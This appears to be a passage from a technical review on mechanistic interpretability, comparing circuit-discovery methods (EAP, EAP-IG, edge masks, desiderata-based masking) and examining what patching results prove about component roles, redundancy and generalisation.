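EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately. A learned mask considers them together, as in Davies and colleagues' search, but with one weight per edge. Edge pruning is one such method. Another is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which Li and Janson developed. Mueller and colleagues describe how it works. Every edge has a parameter θ, its estimated probability of belonging to the circuit. At each training step, the method draws a weight for the edge:

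- With probability θ(1 − θ), the weight is a random number between 0 and 1, and the edge carries a mixture of its original and alternate signals.
- Otherwise the weight is exactly 1 (keep the edge) or exactly 0 (patch it), with 1 more likely if θ is high.

At θ = 0.5, the edge carries a mixture in 25% of draws, and at θ = 0.9 in 9%. These fractional draws provide a gradient, and they become rarer as θ approaches 0 or 1. Rounding should therefore be less of a problem than for a mask that contains fractions throughout training. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions plus a penalty on the number of edges kept.

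Conmy and colleagues had tested a similar mask over components as an alternative to ACDC. They removed the classifier from Cao and colleagues' method and used each weight to mix a component's original and alternate activations. Davies and colleagues mix activations in the same way, so the two methods differ in their training objectives. Conmy and colleagues trained their mask to keep the model's predictions the same.

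### Edges at particular positions

Most automatic searches treat an edge as a single unit for the whole prompt, but a head's contribution can depend on the token position. For instance, the duplicate-token heads matter at the second "John", and whatever they do at "store" may be irrelevant to the task. Wang and colleagues therefore traced heads at particular positions, as Prakash and colleagues did in the box task. Giving every position its own copy of the graph would increase GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges to 480,000 for a 15-token prompt.

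Positions are also hard to compare between prompts, because the repeated name may be the ninth token in one sentence and the twelfth in another. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Tal Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by their role, such as "first name" or "second clause", and match positions by label. They extend EAP to score edges separately for each stretch. A position-aware circuit shows where in the prompt a connection matters, but a person still has to work out what information the connection carries.

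### Routes and roles

These searches test a candidate circuit by patching every edge outside it and checking that the output stays the same. This amounts to an invariance desideratum for everything outside the circuit, combined with a preference for patching as much as possible. Davies and colleagues' method instead patches as little as possible, and its targets are defined by how the output should respond.

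As a result, the two approaches find different things. In the arithmetic example, V carries the value of x, Op carries the operation, and A carries the finished answer. Suppose the alternate prompt has different numbers and a different operation. A circuit that preserves x + y needs V, Op, A and whatever carries y. It also needs the connections from the prompt to each of them, because components inside a circuit compute their outputs from the signals that still reach them. If the search removed the edge that brings x to V, V would pass on the alternate's x and the answer would change. The search therefore returns complete routes, but the result does not show that V carries x and Op carries the operation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say explicitly that localisation does not consider what the parts compute.

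Training a mask on desiderata identifies V and its role, but not how x reached V, because patching copies V's activation from a complete run on the alternate input. It also does not show which later components read x from V.

The choice of alternate inputs narrows this gap somewhat. If the alternate changes only x, an edge that carries y has the same signal in both runs, and the search can drop it. The remaining edges carry x or something computed from x, including the final answer. A second search with an alternate that changes only the operation should return Op and A, but not V. One could then subtract the second circuit from the first to isolate V and the edges that bring x to it. However, repeated ACDC runs can return different edges for the same computation, so some of the difference between the two circuits could be due to variation between runs.

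### Desiderata for edges

A desideratum can apply to edges as well as whole components. We could give each edge its own weight, mix its signals from the two runs as in the search over components, and train the weights on the same triples. EAP is a faster approximation. If m is the target's logit minus the original answer's logit, its gradient can be used to estimate how much patching each edge would move the output towards the target. Either method could show both that a head carries x and which MLPs read x from it.

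Overfitting would be a bigger problem than in the search over components. If we count queries, keys and values separately, LLaMA-13B has about 3.9 million edges, compared with 1,640 components. A sensible first step would be to restrict the search to edges that start at components with a known role.

The sparsity penalty would also favour different solutions. If V receives x through one edge and passes it on to three MLPs, patching the incoming edge has the same effect as patching the three outgoing ones and incurs a smaller penalty. A search for the smallest set of edges would therefore tend to return the point where the fewest edges carry x. To learn which components use x, a researcher would have to exclude the edges up to that point.

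Existing experiments come close to this. Wang and colleagues used the right kind of alternates in their tests for name and position, but patched the heads' whole outputs. Sharma and colleagues learned a mask from targets and patched only the queries of their filter heads, which restricts how the patch can act but does not identify the sender. Prakash and colleagues found the routes with path patching, then determined the roles with desiderata. The edge masks in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and in the 2025 competition based on it were not trained on targets of this kind.

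### Edge searches compared on MIB

The circuit track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, *MIB*, asks how well a method preserves a behaviour at different circuit sizes. For a circuit C, faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is a logit difference. An empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Mueller and colleagues build ten circuits from each method's scores, containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and average the distance between f and 1 over this range. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

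They also trained a small transformer to solve the indirect-object task using a circuit they knew in advance. For this model, the score is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so higher is better. The table gives the results for the indirect-object task.

| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
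|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, stepping through inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, stepping through activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Large circuits dominate the average because each size is weighted by the share of edges it spans. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would still score about 0.035. A difference between scores of 0.02 and 0.03 is therefore weak evidence of which method finds the best small circuit.

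The poor results for exact patching are surprising, since EAP is meant to approximate it. On the known circuit, exact patching did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The second reason could also explain why EAP-IG did well. As its inputs move from one prompt to the other, every signal in the network changes a little, so its gradients partly reflect the effect of an edge while other edges are changing.

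UGS trains all the edges together, so it should have done best if joint effects were the whole explanation. It did well in the table, but on multiple-choice questions in Qwen it scored 0.20, which is worse than the 0.05 scored by the better version of EAP-IG. UGS may be at a disadvantage because it is trained to preserve the model's full set of predictions, while the benchmark measures only the difference between two answers. Mueller and colleagues also trained it with a single sparsity strength and used the resulting ranking to build circuits of every size.

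A second score averages f itself and is higher for circuits that favour the right answer, even if they favour it more strongly than the full model does. Exact patching reached 2.30 on GPT-2 small and 1.21 on Qwen, where random scores gave 0.28, so it found helpful edges in Qwen. UGS scored 0.97 and 0.98, close to the 1 expected of a mask trained to imitate the model. None of these results directly tests Davies and colleagues' method, because no mask in this track had to change the output in a stated way or isolate a variable.

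### Gains in the 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues summarise the BlackboxNLP competition, in which three teams entered circuit methods. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. They averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and also used EAP-IG's scores as starting weights for edge pruning. Averaging all four sets of scores, including those from edge pruning, gave the best results for finding helpful edges, with 2.43 on GPT-2 small and 1.88 on Qwen for the indirect-object task. Good starting weights also help edge pruning converge faster, and they might help a mask trained on desiderata too.

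Nikankin's team changed how edges are selected after scoring. EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some examples and a negative one on others, so they resampled the data and removed edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose the edges with an exact optimisation method instead of a greedy one. The distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's was 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Qwen. The method failed in one case, multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

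Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output. Their results followed almost the same pattern as those of exact edge patching, with values of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen. A method that works well on the most studied model may therefore fail on a newer one, even if it measures effects precisely.

Arad and colleagues report baseline scores that match the benchmark's public test set, but the entries were scored on a private one, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between baselines and entries are not meaningful. They did not compare how much compute the methods use. The table below lists each method's approximate compute per pair of prompts, what it requires, and what it returns.

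| Method | The researcher supplies | Unit | Search | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Two prompts and an output measure | Component | One at a time | A score for each component | One run per component |
| Path patching | The same, plus a receiver at each step | Route between two components | One sender at a time | A score for each sender | One or two runs per sender |
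| ACDC | Two prompts and a threshold | Edge | One at a time, given earlier removals | A circuit without roles | One run per edge |
| EAP | Two prompts and an output measure | Edge | Separate scores, calculated together | A score for each edge | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG | The same, plus a number of steps | Edge | Separate scores, averaged over steps | A score for each edge | One gradient calculation per step, or per step and layer |
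| Edge masks (edge pruning, UGS) | Two prompts and a sparsity strength | Edge | Joint | A circuit without roles | Repeated training passes; UGS exceeded 80 GB of memory on larger models |
| Desiderata-based component masking | Triples with targets and a sparsity strength | Component | Joint | Components with a stated role, without routes | Two forward passes and one backward pass per training epoch |
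| Distributed alignment search | A high-level causal model, a location and a number of directions | Direction in a vector | Joint | Directions for a stated variable, without routes | Two forward passes and one backward pass per training epoch |

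## What meeting the desiderata proves about the components found

Davies and colleagues conclude that their ten components are the circuitry that copies variable values to the last token of LLaMA-13B. What they measured is that patching these components usually produces the target answers. To get from the measurement to the conclusion, we need four premises:

1. No other role would lead to the same targets.
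2. The patched model is in a state that it could also reach on an ordinary prompt.
3. Few or no other sets of this size would have met the desiderata.
4. What holds for the held-out triples also holds for other prompts.

The conclusion itself needs clarifying too, because "these components perform the subtask" can mean several things.

### Redirecting the output, being needed and being complete

Meeting the desiderata establishes only that patching the set of components redirects the output. It does not establish that the model needs those components to answer correctly, or that the set is complete, meaning that no component outside it performs the subtask.

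Suppose heads P and Q both copy the value of x to the last token, and the model uses whichever value has more support there. P gives its value a support of 3, and Q gives its value 1. The original prompt asks for x + y, with x = 2 and y = 3. The alternate prompt has x = 4.

| Experiment | Support for 2 | Support for 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Patch P from the alternate | 1 | 3 | 7 |
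| Ablate P | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ablate P and Q | 0 | 0 | A guess |

Patching P alone produces 7, so {P} meets the change desideratum, and the sparsity penalty keeps Q out of the mask. But P isn't necessary, because Q still supplies the 2 when P is gone. {P} is also incomplete, because it leaves out Q, which performs the same function.

Each claim has its own test:

- **Redirecting the output:** replace the set's activations with those from the alternate input. The desiderata already include this test.
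- **Need:** replace the set's activations with averages over prompts with many different values of x, and leave the other components free to respond. If the model still answers correctly, it does not need the set.
- **Completeness:** ablate part of the set in the full model, then do the same in a model whose other heads have also lost the value of x. If the set is complete, the two models should be equally accurate. To preserve y and the operation, the averages for the other heads should come from prompts that differ only in x.

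In the example, ablating P leaves the answer at 5 in the full model but not in the model without Q, and this difference reveals Q. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to show that their indirect-object circuit was incomplete.

A model can depend on a set of components without depending on any particular one of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a chain of three edges in GPT-2. With every other edge set to zero, the model preferred the right name in 86.7% of the sentences about Mary and John. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the names.

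*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found the same pattern in larger circuits. Removing a whole circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases. But in every model except the smallest, 52% to 79% of the edges were missing from at least one other circuit that performed equally well.

### Roles that the two tests cannot separate

In the search on LLaMA-13B, several roles would pass both Value Dependence and Operation Invariance. The table assumes that x always comes first in the prompt and that y is the same in the original and the alternate.

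| What the patched components carry | Value Dependence | Operation Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| The value of x | Pass | Pass |
| The operation | Fail | Fail |
| The finished answer | Pass | Fail |
| A pointer to where x's value is in the prompt | Fail | Pass |
| The values of both x and y | Pass | Pass |
| The first number in the prompt | Pass | Pass |
| Only the tens digit of x | Usually pass | Pass |

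The pointer fails Value Dependence because it would lead back to the number in the original prompt. The last three roles remain possible. Varying y, reversing the order of the assignments and scoring the whole answer would distinguish them from the role Davies and colleagues had in mind.

More triples can rule out more rival explanations, but only those that somebody has thought of. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) therefore treats agreement with a proposed algorithm as necessary for an explanation, but not as a guarantee that the model uses that algorithm.

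The tests also apply only to the set as a whole, so a component that does something else can stay in the set if it lowers the training loss slightly, as MLP 27 may have done. To show that each component plays the role, we would have to remove the components one at a time and repeat the tests.

### Whether the patched state is realistic

If P were the only component that carries x, patching it from a prompt with x = 4 would put the model in nearly the same state as an ordinary prompt with x = 4 and y = 3. But Q also carries x, so after the patch P supplies a 4 while Q still supplies a 2, and no ordinary prompt gives x two values. The patched state is realistic only if the patched set includes all or nearly all of the components that carry x. The sparsity penalty makes this less likely, because it keeps further heads out of the set once the answer changes reliably.

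Researchers can check how realistic the patched state is. In the third-value triple, the original has x = 2 and y = 3, the alternate has x = 4 and y = 2, and the target is 7. An ordinary prompt with x = 4 and y = 3 also gives 7, so researchers can compare its residual stream with that of the patched run, after the last patched component. Operation Invariance can be checked without patching, because heads that carry only x should have almost the same activations for x + y as for x − y. Davies and colleagues report neither comparison.

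A circuit's measured accuracy and size can depend heavily on the artificial state. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits from all but the smallest model retained at least 80% of their model's accuracy when the other edges had activations from an alternate prompt. When those edges were set to zero, accuracy fell to near chance in the models with 410 million parameters or more. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the sentences about Mary and John with a fixed threshold, it kept an average of 353 edges if removed edges had alternate activations and 2,195 if they were set to zero.

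Their chain of three edges, which runs from the input through the first MLP to the values of head 10.7 and then to the output, illustrates what can go wrong. Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to. In the full model, it makes the right answer less likely.

The chain includes the head's value input but not its query or key inputs. With every other edge set to zero, the head cannot distinguish the tokens and should attend to all of them equally. "John" then counts twice in the head's average and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more. This would explain the 86.7%, but it is not how the full model produces the answer.

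Patching tests based on desiderata avoid extreme model states because the patched activations come from a similar prompt and the rest of the model keeps running. The risk of an abnormal state is greater when searching over directions, because a patch can activate a direction that the model does not normally use for the variable.

### Whether other sets would have worked

An explanation is identifiable if the criteria for a good explanation single it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) tested this on MLPs small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation, trained on Boolean functions. It tried two strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour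 without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under interventions. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

Searching with desiderata is an example of the second strategy, so the same warning applies. But we can't tell from this how many sets of components in a trained transformer would satisfy a particular list of desiderata. Three studies from 2026 examine larger models.

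#### Copying words of different frequency

In the copying task of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C again, and should output D. The 75 circuits come from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC ran three times on each model under each of five conditions: four bands of word frequency and a mixture of them.

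The researchers measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for two runs on the same band and 0.366 for runs on different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search rather than changing the words.

To test whether the differences between the circuits mattered, they started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. They also swapped the residual stream between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations in at least 94% of cases. They conclude that the different circuits share one mechanism.

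Their control experiment makes this conclusion more convincing. They trained small transformers on two rules, with a token at the start of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule required copying a word from the prompt, and the other required recalling a memorised answer. In six models, disabling attention heads impaired only copying, and disabling MLPs impaired only recall.

Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models.

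#### Circuits trained to avoid each other

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for different circuits. They learned a mask over GPT-2's edges, then trained another with an added penalty for every edge the first had selected. Each circuit had to perform the task with all other edges set to zero. They call such a circuit a sheaf.

For the sentences about Mary and John, Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both circuits always gave the right answer, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmark tasks and variants, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active when the model runs normally. They also prove, under assumptions that include approximate linearity, that many different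 sets of edges can produce nearly the same output.

Some of the paper's results suggest that the circuits share more than the 4.1% overlap implies. In 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, while the average circuit had about 930. But those 11 edges alone gave the right answer over 90% of the time. Most of the edges in each circuit therefore add little accuracy beyond the shared ones, and the low overlap among them is weak evidence about how the model finds the answer.

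Another result casts doubt on whether both circuits are active in the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

However, the shared edges are not always necessary. The circuits found for the mixed set of sentences averaged only 52.3% when the chain of three edges was excluded. But when Chen and colleagues divided the sentences by the order of the names and searched each group separately, they again found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three edges.

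#### Overlap that depends on a tie-breaking rule

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits between models instead of within one. They trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. One comparison was between an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

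On proofs that both models solved, the lists of the ten most-used attention heads in each circuit had an overlap of 0.666, or eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by taking heads in numerical order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. Repeated searches on one model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size had 0.75 to 0.77, so even a high overlap is hard to judge without such a baseline.

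Sheng and Fu conclude that whether the two models share a mechanism depends on which kind of circuit researchers extract and how they compare the circuits. They also conclude that papers should report both choices.

#### Deciding whether two circuits share a mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* share an author but interpret low overlap between circuits differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studies copying, has stronger evidence for a shared mechanism because it tested whether parts of one circuit work in place of another's and whether activations are interchangeable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues compared the circuits' accuracy and how their edges are distributed over the layers, but neither comparison shows whether the circuits compute the answer in different ways. The copying study does not rule out several independent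 pathways. It says that doing so would require targeted ablations of multiple circuits.

Sun and Toneva designed a test to compare models, and it might also help here. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether the internal representations of one model's variants are distinguishable from those of the other model. A score of 1 means they are indistinguishable.

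To calibrate the test, they hand-coded six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. All the resulting models had accuracies above 96%, so their answers hardly distinguished them. Their representations did distinguish the two kinds of algorithm, with an average score of 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those and the duplicate-finding ones. However, the variants share an algorithm only if the circuit includes everything the algorithm needs, so the test assumes that the circuit is already right.

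### From edges to whole components

These studies mostly search for edges, and for whole behaviours. A mask over components should be more stable in some respects. Even LLaMA-13B has far fewer components than GPT-2 small has edges, so a component search has fewer near-equivalent options. Two circuits can also share the same components but connect them with different edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges common to all conditions were only 15% of those found in the largest model, but across the five models they connected 48% to 91% of the circuits' components.

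To meet the desiderata, an alternative set of components must also supply the alternate's value of x, not just produce the right answer. The circuit that counts names could not do this for an arbitrary value.

However, redundancy among heads is a reason to expect less stability. If 12 heads carry x equally strongly and any nine are enough to change the answer, there are 220 sets of nine that work. These sets are all the same size, so the sparsity penalty can't determine which one is selected.

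The loss also affects how much runs overlap. When Chen and colleagues trained edge masks to match GPT-2's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.34. With a loss based only on the task's answer, it was 0.06. Davies and colleagues' logit difference compares only two answers, so it resembles the less stable loss.

Davies and colleagues report one training run for each value of λ, so we don't know how much their set would change with another starting mask. Getting the same heads from repeated runs would be informative, since two random sets of ten would share only 0.06 components on average. But it would not prove that the set is unique, because the same optimiser may favour the same solution every time. Penalising components that an earlier mask selected, as Chen and colleagues did with edges, would be a stronger test. With only 1,640 weights to train,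 it should take much less compute than a search over edges, which took about 736 GPU-hours for the 75 circuits in the copying study.

### Prompts unlike the test set

Held-out triples usually come from the same templates as the training triples, so testing on them cannot show whether a mask depends on the layout of the prompt. Testing on Davies and colleagues' multiplication problems cannot show this either, because they change only the operation.

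Work on the indirect-object task suggests that the layout of the prompt matters. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual prompts fall into families that correspond to templates. The same head could keep its general role but carry different internal signals in different templates. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found harmless inputs on which the published circuit fails systematically. Chen and colleagues found circuits for each order of the names, which is further evidence that a result for mixed prompts may not hold for each kind of prompt separately.

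Changing only the words in the prompts can affect how well a circuit works. In the largest model of the copying study, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, while circuits found with common words were right on 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were also larger, so a search on easy prompts may leave out edges that harder prompts need. On a grammar task, however, the asymmetry was reversed in four of five models. A mask trained on one kind of prompt could similarly contain too few heads for another, even if every head in it has the right role.

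### Automating the proposal of roles

Haklay and colleagues studied whether an AI agent, rather than a person, can propose and check roles for the components of a known circuit. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, could examine attention patterns, patch activations, write new prompts and see which tokens a component's output promotes. In each round it stated three to five hypotheses and designed experiments to test them. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. A separate step then grouped components with similar roles.

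Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits, using GPT-5 as the judge. By this measure, the agent often agreed with the human researchers, but it did no better overall than a system that received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments.

Agreement with published work is also a poor test of discovery. When asked directly, Claude listed the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory. For the box task, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the experimental results for the indirect-object circuit with shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent did use the evidence, but memory may have helped it cope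 with moderate noise.

The measure based on swapping heads' weights does not depend on published explanations. For the box task, the agent's groups scored −0.13 on average, about a quarter of the way from random groups to the published ones, so the agent found some structure, but much less than the researchers had.

The agent was more useful for questioning existing labels. Earlier work had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent did not find this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

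Such an agent could be used with desiderata to propose rival roles and write triples that distinguish them, though Haklay and colleagues did not try this. Memorisation would matter less here, because a role recalled from a paper can still fail when we patch the network. But the agent might propose only familiar roles and miss the same rivals that people do.

### Checks for a mask study

The premises and the three claims suggest six checks. The table shows what published studies with learned masks have done.

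| Check | What it tests | Results with learned masks |
|---|---|---|
| Rival desiderata | Whether another role fits | Davies and colleagues tested the value against the finished answer; Prakash and colleagues tested object, label and position; Sharma and colleagues tested a criterion against a chosen item |
| Random masks of equal size | Whether any set of this size would work | Sharma and colleagues: 79 random heads never produced the target |
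| Repeated seeds | Whether other sets work | Davies and colleagues report one run per λ |
| New prompt templates | Whether the role depends on the layout | Prakash and colleagues: 18% to 38% success on altered box prompts; Sharma and colleagues: almost no effect with the question before the list; Davies and colleagues changed only the operation |
| Ablation | Whether the model needs the set | Sharma and colleagues: accuracy fell to 22.5%; Prakash and colleagues ablated whole groups found by path patching; Davies and colleagues report none |
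| A model with a known circuit | Whether the search returns the right components | Mueller and colleagues tested a mask over edges, without desiderata; Davies and colleagues report none |

Sharma and colleagues' filter heads have the broadest support among these examples. The LLaMA-13B result rests mainly on the rival desiderata and the transfer to multiplication.

Patching ten random components of LLaMA-13B would probably change almost nothing, so a random mask would score about the same as the unpatched model and be easy to beat on Value Dependence. A more demanding control would use ten heads drawn from the same layers as the mask being tested, or from the heads with the largest effects when patched alone.

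Sun and Toneva's hand-coded models are a possible starting point for the known circuit, because each algorithm has intermediate results that a desideratum could target. For example, a search for the components that carry the sorted list should succeed in a model that sorts and fail in one that counts duplicates, which would test for both missed components and false positives.

The score should measure behaviour as well as overlap with the known circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that circuits from edge attribution patching could share many components with circuits found by hand and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. A mask could also include most of the right heads but miss the one that determines whether patching changes the model's answer.
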